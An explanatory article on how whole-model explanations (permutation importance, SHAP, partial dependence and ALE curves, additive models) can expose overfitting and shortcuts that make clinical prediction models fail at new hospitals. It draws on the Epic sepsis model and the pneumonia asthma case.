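# Whole-model explanations of machine learning models and the detection of failure in new populations and settings

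## Why good test scores can hide failure in a new setting

A machine learning model is a rule that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases. A hospital risk model takes a patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results and returns the estimated chance of an outcome such as death or a serious infection. Many models contain thousands or even billions of fitted numbers, too many for anyone to read. A global explanation summarizes how such a model behaves as a whole, in a form such as rules, a small decision tree, a set of curves or a ranking of the inputs. These summaries can help people find faults before a model goes into service, particularly reliance on patterns that held where the model was built but will not hold where it will be used. Hospitals make a good first case because they differ from one another and record their patients' outcomes, but image classifiers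 and language models also rely on such patterns.

### Overfitting and poor transfer

Developers usually split their examples at random into two parts. They fit the model to one part, the training data, and test it on the other, the held-out data. Each held-out example has a label that gives the true outcome, so developers can check the model's predictions on examples it was not fitted to.

Medical studies mostly report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model gets 1, a coin flip gets 0.5, and a model that scores below 0.5 tends to rank patients backwards. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it. A model can therefore rank patients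 very well and still predict risk percentages that are badly wrong.

An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training data, such as the fact that three of the four patients with some rare combination of readings died. It scores well on the training data but poorly on new patients from the same hospital. Testing on held-out data reveals this, because the chance patterns do not recur there.

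Poor transfer is harder for developers to detect. The model does well on both the training data and the held-out data, but badly at another hospital. A random split cannot reveal the problem, because anything peculiar to the first hospital is present in both parts. Detecting it requires external validation, a test of the finished model on labelled data from a different place, period or population. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) calls good performance on a fresh sample from the same population "reproducibility" and good performance in a different population "transferability".

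*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "local overfitting" when a model learns patterns specific to one hospital. This problem needs a different remedy from ordinary overfitting, because adding more patients from the same hospital usually reduces ordinary overfitting but won't help a model that has learned that hospital's patterns.

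### What changes between two hospitals

Write x for a patient's inputs and y for the outcome. *Out of distribution learning in bioinformatics* starts from the identity

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

where p(x) describes which patients turn up and p(y|x) gives the chance of each outcome for a patient with inputs x. Distribution shift is any difference between the data behind a model and the data it meets in use. In covariate shift p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. In concept shift p(y|x) changes.

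*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gives hypothetical examples of covariate shift and concept shift for a model that warns of deterioration in heart patients. In the covariate shift example, a specialist cardiac centre receives patients with higher levels of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, than the general hospital that supplied the training data. In the concept shift example, the new hospital intervenes earlier, so fewer patients with the same readings deteriorate. The paper adds that in the first case predicted risk would rise with no matching rise in events. But if the model was accurate to begin with, that isn't covariate shift, because p(y|x) would have stayed the same and the sicker patients would have had more events too.

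Covariate shift and concept shift can each raise a model's average error, but in different ways. The average error is the sum, over all kinds of patient, of p(x), the share of patients who are of kind x, times the error on those patients. Covariate shift changes p(x). If a model predicts badly for very old patients, those errors raise its average more at a hospital with many such patients than at one with few. Concept shift changes the errors themselves, even for kinds of patient that were common in the developers' data.

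Real shifts tend to combine covariate shift and concept shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compares the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The share of patients who set off a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, which would have raised the share to 14% even if the number of alerts had stayed the same. The rest of the rise came from a 43% increase in alerts per day. The mix of patients had clearly changed, but nobody could tell from alert counts whether the same readings now meant something different. Covariate shift can be seen in the inputs alone, but a pure concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, so detecting it takes outcomes or knowledge of how the new setting works.

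### Shortcuts, and why equal scores prove so little

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in the settings where people will use the model. Suppose that doctors at one hospital order a blood culture, a test for infection, for exactly those patients whose vital signs look dangerous. Let a be 1 for dangerous vital signs and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 if a doctor ordered a culture. At this hospital a and c are always equal, so the score

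s = w·a + (1 − w)·c

comes out the same for every w between 0 and 1. There are endlessly many models here, with identical results on every held-out patient.

Suppose the three models are then used at a hospital that orders a culture for everyone on arrival, so that c is always 1. The model with w = 1 ignores cultures and works as before. The model with w = 0 gives every patient the same score, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. The model with w = 0.5 still ranks patients correctly, but its lowest score has risen from 0 to 0.5, so an alarm set at 0.4 goes off for every patient. No test at the first hospital could have distinguished the three models. In practice two inputs rarely agree perfectly, but the same problem arises if they agree often enough that the difference between the models' test results is too small to distinguish from random variation.

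The fitting method often determines which of such models is selected. Bohlen and colleagues moved intensive-care models between a hospital in Dresden and MIMIC-IV, a public American database, and found that complex models lost disproportionately more performance than simple ones.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed the model on pooled data from three health care organisations and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

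Two outside tests of the Epic Sepsis Model had very different results. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan ran one, which the university describes in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists its detailed figures. *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023) reports the other, from a 746-bed hospital in Greenville, South Carolina.

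| | Michigan | Greenville |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 38,455 | 11,512 |
| How the researchers identified sepsis | Criteria close to those of US health agencies | Diagnosis codes |
| Stays with sepsis | 6.6% | 10.2% |
| Score that counts as an alert | 6 or more | 5 or more |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.834 |
| Share of sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 86.0% |
| Share of other patients not flagged | 83% | 80.8% |
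| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 33.8% |

Cull and colleagues also found that deaths among high-scoring patients who had not yet received suitable antibiotics fell from 24.3% to 15.9% after the alerts began. A before-and-after comparison at one hospital cannot show that the alerts caused the fall, and the researchers call the study hypothesis-generating.

In the table, the Greenville and Michigan results are similar for patients without sepsis. Almost all of the difference is among patients who had sepsis, for whom its definition and time of onset matter most. The difference therefore may not mean that the model worked in Greenville and failed in Michigan. Singh attributed the gap between Michigan's figure and Epic's to how sepsis was defined and when it was judged to begin. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened.

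Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much timing matters. Using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, they changed only which of the model's predictions counted. When they counted every prediction up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87 and the model flagged 79% of sepsis cases. When they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the AUROC was 0.62 and the model flagged 38%. When they counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician had begun to act (an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test), the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and the model flagged 20%. Results for one model at one hospital can therefore differ more than the results from Michigan and Greenville did. Greenville's results resemble Michigan's when every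 prediction up to discharge is counted, but this doesn't prove that the Greenville team counted late predictions.

Some of the variation does come from place. Patel and colleagues report AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine networked hospitals in a single study, where rival research teams cannot be the explanation. Their pooled estimate for the model is 0.65, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70 that lies wholly below Epic's range. (The pool is thinner than it sounds: two of its three studies cover the same Michigan hospital in overlapping years, and Greenville is not in it.)

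Kamran and colleagues' result also looks like a real case of the blood-culture shortcut. Leaving out predictions made after a culture order cut the AUROC to 0.53, the largest drop for any single kind of order. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". Such data identify sepsis very well in old records but are of little use to a doctor who has already ordered the test.

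Another possible explanation is that any model has less data to work with early in a stay. Results for Epic's second version count against this, because it performed well above chance even on early records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it at four health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own past patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites, and fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians first acted. But the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's alarm threshold could catch a very different share of its cases.

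### How seldom anyone checks

Few developers test their models outside the setting where they built them, although testing a model wherever someone wants to use it is the obvious way to catch these failures. Alpers and Westphal searched titles and abstracts for 2025 and found 4,354 publications that developed or validated a clinical prediction model, of which 604, or 13.9%, described an attempt at external validation. That was the highest share of any year since 2001, but it may be an overestimate. When they read 90 such papers from 2021 in full, they found that about a fifth only discussed external validation as future work.

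Counts of external validation within single specialities are similar or worse. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* finds one externally validated study among 26. In intensive care, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found 84 among 572 (14.7%), and most of the 84 drew on the same two American databases. The AUROC fell by an average of 0.037 at the new hospital, but results varied widely. The loss exceeded 0.05 in about half the studies and reached 0.391 in the worst case, while a few models improved. The average is therefore not much help to a hospital deciding about one particular model.

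There are so many clinical prediction models that validation is unlikely to catch up. Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, estimate that nearly 250,000 articles presenting such models had appeared by 2024. Validation also needs labels, and a hospital that has just bought a model may wait months or years to record enough outcomes, perhaps while already using the model.

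### What a whole-model summary might add

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, for example by giving each input variable a share of one patient's score. A global explanation summarises the model's behaviour over all its inputs or a stated subset of them, such as patients over 80. A clinician can read many local explanations and still not know how the model behaves for other patients.

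Some models are simple enough to serve as their own global explanation. Others are black boxes, where people can supply inputs and see outputs but the workings are hidden or too complex to read. The first Epic model was a penalised logistic regression, little more than a weighted sum, but it was proprietary, so Kamran and colleagues inferred from its scores what it relied on.

One way into a black box f is to train a surrogate g, a simple and readable model that imitates it. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of a stated set of n inputs on which the two give the same output:

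fidelity = (number of inputs x with g(x) = f(x)) / n

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate matches the model, not whether the model is right, so a faithful copy of a bad model scores high. Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the model on every dialysis patient and agrees on everyone else. Where dialysis patients make up 5% of patients, fidelity is 95%. At a kidney centre where they make up 40%, it is 60%, although neither the surrogate nor the model has changed.

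A global explanation might let a reader spot a pattern that won't hold in a new setting before any labelled data from that setting exist. The first Epic model makes this seem plausible. Wong and colleagues note that it used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who saw antibiotic orders near the top of a list of its inputs could have asked, without any outcome data from Michigan, how useful a warning is once the patient is on the drug. Bohlen and colleagues argue that interpretability techniques can show which clinical features are likely to make a model brought in from another hospital fail, though they had patient data from both hospitals when they did this.

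For a summary of the model to help a reader foresee failure in a new hospital, it has to show the pattern the model relies on, and the reader has to recognise that pattern as local. This is easy with blood-culture orders, because any clinician knows that ordering habits vary. But if a given heart rate implied something different at the new hospital because patients there are treated sooner, the summary would not show the change, since it describes the model, and the model is the same in both places. The reader has to compare the summary with what she knows about the new hospital.

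## Feature rankings and effect curves

Feature rankings and effect curves are the most common whole-model summaries of a black box. A feature is one input column, such as age or heart rate. A ranking scores each feature by how much the model depends on it, and an effect curve plots how the average prediction changes as one feature increases. An analyst can produce either by feeding the model altered patient records and noting its predictions. Permutation importance, SHAP values, partial dependence and accumulated local effects work on any model. Developers can also build models whose effect curves are part of the model itself and therefore exact.

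### Two ways to rank features

Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, measures how much worse a model gets when one feature becomes useless. The analyst records the model's error on patients with known outcomes. She then shuffles one column, say age, so that each patient keeps her own blood pressure but gets some other patient's age, and measures the error again. The rise in error is the score for age. For n patients,

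importance of feature j = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

where xᵢ is patient i, xᵢ′ is the same patient with a shuffled value of feature j, yᵢ is her outcome and L is a measure of error. One shuffle can be lucky, so software repeats it. A worked example in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, part of the documentation of a popular Python library, shuffles each column of a diabetes dataset 30 times. The model's score is 0.356 with the data intact. Shuffling body mass index removes 0.176 of that on average, with a standard deviation of 0.048.

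SHAP values start from one patient's prediction and give each feature a share of the difference between it and the average prediction, using Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S have this patient's values and the others take values from a background sample. That sample can be anything from one row of column averages to the entire training set, according to *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020). A feature's SHAP value is the average change in v when that feature joins the set, over every order in which the features could join.

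Suppose a model uses only age and lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation. Its average predicted risk is 10%. Fixing one patient's age raises this to 16%, fixing her lactate alone raises it to 14%, and fixing both gives her actual prediction, 26%. Then

SHAP value of age = ½ · (16 − 10) + ½ · (26 − 14) = 9 points

and the same sum for lactate gives 7 points. Together they make 16, which is exactly the gap between 26 and 10. To turn such local explanations into a ranking, the analyst averages their sizes over a dataset:

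SHAP importance of feature j = (1/n) · Σᵢ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|

where φⱼ(xᵢ) is the SHAP value of feature j for patient i. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling, but it also discards their direction.

Permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on a feature, so it requires known outcomes. SHAP importance measures how far a feature moves the predictions, whether or not that makes them more accurate. Because it doesn't require outcomes, some teams also use it to watch for distribution shift.

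### Two ways to draw a curve

For a partial dependence curve, the analyst sets every patient's age to 40, leaves everything else alone and averages the predictions. She repeats this for 41, 42 and so on. At the value v,

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(v, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)

where xᵢ,₋ⱼ stands for patient i's other features. Some of these patients are very odd. A 90-year-old with a pacemaker and dementia becomes a 40-year-old with a pacemaker and dementia, and the model may never have met anyone like that.

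Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid this by making only small changes. The method comes from Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. The analyst cuts the range of ages into K intervals holding equal numbers of patients. For each patient aged 60 to 65, she takes the prediction at 65 minus the prediction at 60, with the patient's other features unchanged, and averages these differences. If the average is 1.5 points, and 2 points for the next interval, 65 to 70, the curve rises by 3.5 points between 60 and 70. In symbols,

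ALEⱼ(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, xᵢ,₋ⱼ) − f(zₖ₋₁, xᵢ,₋ⱼ) ] − constant

where the outer sum runs over the intervals up to the one containing v, the inner sum runs over the nₖ patients in interval k, and zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are that interval's edges. The constant centres the curve on zero. ALE is also cheap. It takes two predictions per patient however fine the intervals are, while a partial dependence curve with 50 points takes 50.

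### Finding what a model has memorised

Suppose a hospital builds a model to predict readmission within a year and leaves the patient-number column in the data by mistake. The numbers follow the order of registration and have nothing to do with who comes back. A flexible model can use them anyway, by cutting the range into narrow bands and giving a high risk to the bands where training patients happened to return. These invented figures give the share of wrong predictions:

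| Column shuffled | Error on training data | Rise | Error on held-out data | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | | 27% | |
| Patient number | 26% | 24 points | 27% | 0 points |
| Lactate | 15% | 13 points | 36% | 9 points |
| Age | 10% | 8 points | 33% | 6 points |

The top row shows that the model overfits, and the other rows show which feature is responsible. Patient number is the most important feature on the training data but has no importance on the held-out data, so the model has memorised it. Without the information in that column, the model does about as badly on training patients as on new ones, so the column accounts for nearly all of the gap in performance.

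Both scikit-learn and *Boosted decision trees* (2022) recommend this comparison, though they say only that such a feature may cause overfitting. The caution is reasonable, because a weak but genuine feature can score near zero on a small held-out set by chance. The comparison also doesn't work with every kind of score. Random forests (models that average many decision trees) often come with a built-in ranking, but *Faking feature importance* (2022) points out that it uses only the training data. SHAP importance won't work either, because the model's predictions for held-out patients still depend on their numbers, so the column would get a high SHAP score on both sets.

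Even with permutation importance, the comparison detects memorised noise but not shortcuts. Suppose instead that the heart clinic, whose patients often return, issues patient numbers from its own block. The number then predicts readmission on both the training data and the held-out data, so it scores high on both. A reader who knows that other hospitals number their patients differently can still object when she sees it near the top of the held-out ranking.

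The shape of an effect curve can reveal overfitting. For example, a curve of predicted mortality against age might climb steadily to age 90, then jump to 45% at 91, drop to 12% at 93 and return to 40% at 94. A real drop in risk at 93 is implausible. If the training data include only three patients of each age above 90, a single death changes the death rate at that age by 33 percentage points, and a flexible model will fit that change. Such errors matter most at a hospital with many very old patients. Analysts often mark the number of patients at each age along the bottom of the plot to show where data are sparse. A smooth curve in a sparse region is only mildly reassuring, because some fitting methods draw smooth curves even where there are no data.

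If refitting the model on different subsets of the data moves a zigzag in the curve, the zigzag was noise, and averaging the curves from several fits reduces it. Drawing the curve on both training and held-out data helps little. In simulations, *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) found negligible bias in partial dependence and ALE curves computed on training data, even for overfitted models.

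### Averages that hide opposite effects

Suppose a higher drug dose raises predicted risk by 10 points in patients with kidney failure and lowers it by 10 points in everyone else. If half the patients have kidney failure, the partial dependence curve for dose is flat, even though dose changes every prediction. At a hospital where 80% of patients have kidney failure, the same increase in dose raises the same model's predicted risk by an average of 0.8 · 10 − 0.2 · 10 = 6 points.

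Apley considers the case f = x₁ · x₂, where both features average zero. With x₁ fixed at v, the average prediction is v times zero, so the partial dependence curve is flat. ALE doesn't solve the problem. Its curve is also flat when the features are independent, and when they have unit variance and correlation ρ, it is the parabola ρ(v² − 1)/2. Apley advises against interpreting either curve without looking at how the two features act together. Such a feature can still rank high, because shuffling it reduces accuracy and its SHAP values are large in both directions. A feature with a high rank and a flat curve is therefore worth checking for interactions.

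One remedy is to draw a separate curve for each patient, f(v, xᵢ,₋ⱼ), instead of only the average. In the drug example, half of the curves would rise and half would fall. With thousands of patients the plot is too crowded to read, so *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) introduces GADGET, a method that groups the curves automatically. GADGET measures how far the curves spread around their average, ignoring differences in height, so parallel curves add nothing to the spread. It then searches for the feature split, such as patients with and without kidney failure, that leaves the least spread within each group. The average curve for each group of patients with similarly shaped curves is called a regional effect.

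### Patients who could not exist

Shuffling one column breaks its link with all the others. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so its predictions for them depend on how the fitting method extrapolates, which distorts the importance score. The 2021 journal version, with Zhou as an additional author, is titled *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.

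Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the effect on simulated data, where they knew the correct ranking. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, and feature 9 had a weight of 1.2. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, they ranked above features 3 to 5 in random forests and neural networks, and often above feature 9. In plain linear models, the features stayed in the correct order.

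A smaller simulation shows why. The outcome depended only on x₁, and x₂ was correlated with x₁. Shuffling x₂ produces cases with a high x₁ and a low x₂, which are almost absent from the training data. Each tree in the forest predicts the outcome for these cases by averaging training cases from one end of the data or the other. The forest's predictions for them vary with x₂, so x₂ appears important even though it does not affect the outcome.

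Correlation can also lower scores. *Boosted decision trees* notes that if two features carry the same information and the analyst shuffles only one, the model can still use the other. An antibiotic order and a blood-culture order might each rank low in a sepsis model that relies heavily on the pair. Shuffling the two features together avoids this.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found extreme extrapolation in a regression model of Boston house prices. Shuffling the residential zoning column raised the squared error by about 220. Guessing the average price for every house would give a squared error of only about 84, so the increase can't measure lost information. SHAP values had the same problem, because they also mix one house's features with another's. For a house with a predicted price of $6,000, the property-tax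 column got a SHAP value of $448,000, and one of the predictions used to calculate it was minus $1 million. The linear model included products of pairs of features, which can become enormous for unusual combinations. A random forest's scores on the same data changed much less.

Conditional permutation is the usual remedy. The analyst predicts the feature from all the others, shuffles only the prediction errors and adds them back:

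new xⱼ = (xⱼ predicted from the other features) + (another patient's prediction error)

A patient's new age then stays plausible given her other features. Borgonovo and colleagues first convert each column to a bell-shaped scale, which keeps the new values within the observed range. Their version lowered the zoning score from 220 to 0.72. They prove that the new data follow the original distribution only if the features are related in a particular way (a Gaussian copula); otherwise the method is an approximation. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) offers a statistical test that flags ordinary scores distorted by extrapolation.

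Another remedy is to refit the model after shuffling or removing the feature. In data on bicycle rentals, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant after refitting. However, the new model can switch to other features, so refitting measures what the data contain rather than how much the original model relies on the feature. A hospital that has bought a finished model also can't refit it.

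ALE effect curves largely avoid extrapolation. Apley generated 50 datasets with two closely correlated features and fitted a neural network to each. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time, while many partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

Conditional permutation can hide a model's reliance on a feature, which matters when the model moves to a new setting. At the hospital described earlier, doctors order a blood culture for exactly the patients with dangerous vital signs. Once the vital signs are known, the culture column has no variation left to shuffle, so its conditional score is zero, even for a model that uses nothing but cultures. Ordinary shuffling creates patients with normal vital signs and a culture, and that model's accuracy collapses. This hospital never sees such patients, but they are routine at a hospital that cultures everyone on arrival.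 It therefore makes sense to compute both scores. A large gap between them marks a feature whose role depends on a correlation, and someone who knows the new hospital can judge whether that correlation will hold there. Some gaps will be harmless because the correlation holds at every hospital, like the one between pregnancy and sex.

### Retraining the model

A ranking may change when developers refit the same kind of model with a new random seed or a slightly different sample. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, fitted 50 boosted-tree models to a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. In these models, each small tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Two tumour measurements, perimeter and area, have a correlation of 0.98. Their order by SHAP importance differed in 48% of comparisons between two models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another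 pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped only 2% of the time, so strong correlation alone did not cause the instability.

Across all 435 pairs of features, 37% swapped places in more than a tenth of comparisons. Some of this came from using different test patients each time, because the figure fell to 23% with a fixed test set. In a direct comparison, 91% of pairs were unstable under permutation importance and 41% under SHAP importance. Caraker and colleagues also proved that some instability is unavoidable. If two features are interchangeable, equally good models exist that rely on them in opposite orders, so a ranking that describes each model correctly and never declares a tie must change from model to model.

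In other recent tests, feature rankings range from very stable to very unstable. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.990 between SHAP rankings from differently seeded random forests on elite-league data, and 0.909 for neural networks. But a high correlation over a whole list can hide disagreement about the top features. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) compares six models that predict whether a shipment goes by air or by surface. Correlations between their full rankings ran from 0.83 to 0.98, mainly because the models agreed that most of the 47 features barely mattered. The overlap between their top-five lists averaged only 0.44, where 1 means identical lists and sharing three features out of five gives 0.43. Over 20 refits of the same model, the overlap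 was 0.80 for boosted trees, 0.76 for random forests and 0.38 for a small neural network.

Feature rankings can be just as unstable on medical and biological data. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) fitted models to resampled data from the Framingham heart study. The two blood pressure readings were the top two predictors in one model and ranked at the bottom in some others. In *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026) retrained neural networks on molecular data from virus-infected cells, changing only the randomness of training. Some molecules that ranked at the top in one run fell below the median in another. They checked whether the top molecules were just being replaced by others from the same biological pathways,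 but the top pathways changed too. The dataset had only 60 samples, so considerable instability is unsurprising.

In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) grouped the best model for each of 35 datasets with any rivals whose error was within 5% of its own. They averaged each group's partial dependence curves and drew a confidence band around the average. In 15 of the 29 datasets that allowed the comparison, less than 70% of the best model's curve lay inside the band. This probably exaggerates the disagreement, because the band describes uncertainty about the average. It tends to narrow as more models are added, and a curve outside it may still resemble those of several rivals.

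Much of the instability reflects real differences between the models. When Caraker and colleagues recomputed SHAP values for one fixed neural network with new background samples, 11% of feature pairs were unstable, compared with 87% when they retrained the network. Balfaqih and Arief found that neutralising each model's top five features changed its predictions about four times as much as neutralising five random ones, so the models were using the features that ranked highest. An unstable ranking is therefore useful evidence about transfer, because it suggests that the training data do not determine which features a model will rely on, as in the blood-culture example.

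Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP importance over at least 25 models. In their simulated data this cut the swaps to below 1%, but the order of tumour perimeter and area still changed 30% of the time. The order stopped changing with averages of 50, which is weak evidence because they had only 50 models. Averaging is a good way to learn which features matter in the data, but a hospital runs one model, and an average over others could hide a shortcut that only the hospital's model uses. The hospital needs that model's own ranking, with closely correlated features scored as a group, and a new ranking whenever the vendor retrains the model.

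## Additive models whose curves can be read directly

An additive model has one curve for each feature and adds up the values it reads off them. Partial dependence and ALE curves are averages, and a black box may treat individual patients quite differently from its average. In an additive model the computer uses the curves themselves to make each prediction, so there is nothing behind them for an average to hide. The general form, which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1986, is the generalised additive model (GAM):

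g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + ... + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome such as death is its probability p. The baseline b is the same for everyone, and each shape function fⱼ turns one feature's value into a contribution. The link function g lets the sum take any value while p stays between 0 and 1, and is usually the log odds, g(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). With this link, if every shape function is a straight line, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

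*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, published by Caruana, Lou and colleagues in 2015, describes a model that predicts a pneumonia patient's risk of death by adding up log odds. The average risk of about 10% corresponds to log odds of −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the patient's other features add nothing, the total is about −0.85, and her predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or 30%. Adding 1 for fever would raise a 10% risk to 23%, but a 50% risk to 73%. The curve gives the exact change in log odds for every patient, but the change in percentage points depends on the patient's risk before the feature is added.

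One curve per feature isn't always enough. The drug in the earlier example, which raised risk in patients with kidney failure and lowered it in everyone else, needs a term that depends on dose and kidney failure together. Caruana and colleagues therefore used an extension called GA²M, which adds terms for some pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = b + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A reader can view each pairwise term as a heat map. The fitting procedure learns the single curves first, then ranks all pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain and keeps the best few. The pneumonia data have 46 features, which form 1,035 possible pairs, and the final model uses 10 of them. One of the 10 combines age with cancer. Among cancer patients the youngest have the highest risk, whereas among other patients risk rises with age.

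### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used additive model built from small decision trees. Training starts with the same prediction for every patient and calculates the residuals, which are the differences between actual outcomes and predictions. It then fits a small tree to the residuals using only age, which might split the patients at 67, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the age curve. It updates the residuals and does the same for heart rate and each remaining feature, then returns to age. This cycle repeats many times, until predictions for a separate set of patients stop improving.

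Each tree for a single curve uses only one feature, so all the age trees add up to one step function of age. The finished model is little more than a set of lookup tables. Developers usually repeat the procedure on random resamples of the data and average the curves, which reduces overfitting. The spread between the repeats gives error bars. Caruana and colleagues used 100 repeats for the pneumonia model.

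Taking the features in turn matters when two of them carry the same information. At the hospital where doctors order a blood culture for exactly the patients with dangerous vital signs, an EBM would split the credit about evenly between culture orders and vital signs, and both curves would rise. A method that always picks the most useful feature next could put all the weight on one of them and leave the other's curve flat. The even split makes the model depend partly on culture orders, but a reader can see that dependence in the curve.

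An additive model's curves are the model itself, so their fidelity is 100% on any set of inputs. If the model has no pairwise terms, the impossible patients described in the previous section aren't a problem either, because a given change in age changes a patient's log odds by the same amount whatever her other features are. The age curve can therefore be drawn without averaging over 40-year-olds with dementia.

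However, the curves describe the model exactly without explaining the disease. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves reflect correlations, and that adding or removing a feature and refitting the model would change some of the other features' curves.

### The asthma curve

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

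In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, even though asthma is a lung disease. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where highly effective treatment brought their death rate down. Hospitals that relied on a model using this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent home people who badly needed treatment.

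The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns that they had no way to find. If pregnant women had also received prompt treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia. They therefore gave up the more accurate networks and chose logistic regression, in which they could correct the weight on asthma by hand.

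Caruana and colleagues later fitted additive models to one of the project's datasets, in which 10.86% of the 14,199 patients died. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the researchers found no patients in that range. The records contained a zero for 91% of patients, which meant that their heart rate was either normal or not measured. A hospital that records actual heart rates would give the model values such as 75, which were absent from its training data.

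The danger in the asthma pattern comes from a variable that the model doesn't have. None of the 46 features records treatment, so the model learns an average over the treatments that asthma patients happened to receive:

P(death | asthma) = P(intensive care | asthma) · P(death | asthma, intensive care) + P(ordinary care | asthma) · P(death | asthma, ordinary care)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 6% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% die without it. If a hospital gives intensive care to 95% of them, their overall death rate is 0.95 · 6 + 0.05 · 25, or about 7%, which is below the average for all patients. At a hospital that gives intensive care to only 20% of them, the rate is about 21%. The model predicts 7% at both hospitals, even though the same inputs go with a different risk at the second, a change called concept shift.

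As with other shortcuts, testing on held-out patients can't reveal the problem. External validation would also miss it if the second hospital rushed asthma patients to intensive care too. Using the model could also make its predictions wrong, even at the hospitals that supplied the data, if doctors relied on its low scores and stopped admitting asthma patients.

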